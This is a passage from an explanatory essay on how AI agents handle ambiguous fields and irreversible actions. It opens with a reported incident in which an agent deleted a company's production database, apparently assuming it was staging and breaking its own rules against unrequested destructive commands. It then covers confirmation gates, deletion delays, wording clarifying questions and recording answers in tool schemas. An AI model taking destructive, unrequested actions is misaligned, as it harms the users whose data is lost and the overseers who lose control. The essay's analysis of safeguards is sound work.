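For more than a day, the loss looked permanent. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and e-mails. Railway then recovered the data. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026). The agent could not have known that the data was recoverable, so it should have treated the deletion as irreversible.

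Suppose that losing the database would have cost €100,000 and that the agent was 99% sure the deletion would affect only staging. The expected loss was then €1,000, far more than the €15 cost of asking Crane for a working credential. The agent would have needed to be 99.985% sure to justify acting without asking. If nobody had been available, it should have stopped, because leaving a task unfinished in a test environment does very little harm.

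However, the agent would probably have got this calculation wrong. If it believed the deletion affected only staging, the same misreading would have led it to estimate a tiny loss. Its instructions apparently included rules against guessing and against running destructive commands the user had not requested, but these didn't prevent the mistake either.

For irreversible actions, the estimate of the loss should therefore come from outside the agent. The provider could mark these calls as irreversible, and the software that runs the agent could refuse them until a person confirms. Crane argues for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. The person should see what the call will destroy, because someone who sees only "Delete volume?" might make the same assumption about staging that the agent did.

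Railway chose to reduce the loss instead. Deletions through the API now also take 48 hours to become permanent. This delay protects against misreadings nobody thought to ask about, as long as someone notices the mistake within that time.

### Writing a question that someone can answer

An agent that decides to ask can still choose a question that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If it asks "What does `amount` mean?", a busy colleague may reply "the amount to refund". If it asks "Shall I refund €119?", the colleague may say yes simply because the sum matches the invoice.

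A good question names the field, the rival readings, the evidence for each, the consequence of each and the person or team that owns the definition:

> To the billing team, as owners of `issue_refund`: does `amount` include tax? The field's description is only "The amount to refund." I found one earlier refund, but it was for an untaxed sale, so it fits both readings. For this €119 invoice, I would send 119. The customer would get €119.00 if the amount includes tax, or €141.61 if the server adds tax. About 5,000 refunds a year use this field. I am holding this one until you reply. If you aren't sure, who would know?

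The two results in euros matter most because even a colleague who has never thought about the field can see that €141.61 is wrong and look up how to avoid it. The last sentence gives the colleague an alternative to guessing. The number of refunds shows why a question about one €119 invoice deserves proper attention.

The person who assigned the task often doesn't own the definition of the field. A customer service employee can confirm that the customer should get all the money back, but may know no more than the agent about how the server handles tax. The vendor owns the definitions of its own fields, while a policy, such as when to release goods after a payment status like ACSC, belongs to whoever bears the loss if the decision is wrong.

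*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) offers a way to measure whether a question was useful. It compares how likely a model is to produce the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log [P(correct answer with the reply) / P(correct answer without it)]

In its example, a user asks for an operating loss from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The reply to "Which year?" would make the correct figure much more likely, while the reply to "Do you want it in a table?" would hardly affect that likelihood. This measure requires a known correct answer, so it suits training an agent but not choosing a question about a field that nobody has explained yet.

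If an agent has several doubts, it should start with the one that affects the result most. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affected success on software tasks, then trained a model to prioritize its questions accordingly.

### Recording the answer

An answer in a chat window helps only one agent, and only once. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same call, as antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee explained on the support forum that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. The answer was clear and correct, but an agent about to call `volumeDelete` was unlikely to see it on the forum.

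The best place for an answer is the tool description or the schema, because the agent reads those before every call. For the refund field, the entry could be:

> `amount`: euros, including tax. The server does not add tax. The billing team confirmed this on December 4, 2026, for version 3 of the API.

The name and date let a later reader judge whether to trust the entry. If an agent worked out the meaning from old refunds and nobody has confirmed it, the entry should include that too.

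Entries also go out of date. A note that `volumeDelete` erases data immediately was correct in mid-April 2026 and wrong two weeks later. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, written after the change, a customer deleted a volume, received a success message, still found the volume there and concluded that the deletion had failed. Railway replied that it had worked, and that volumes containing data now remain for 48 hours before they are permanently removed.
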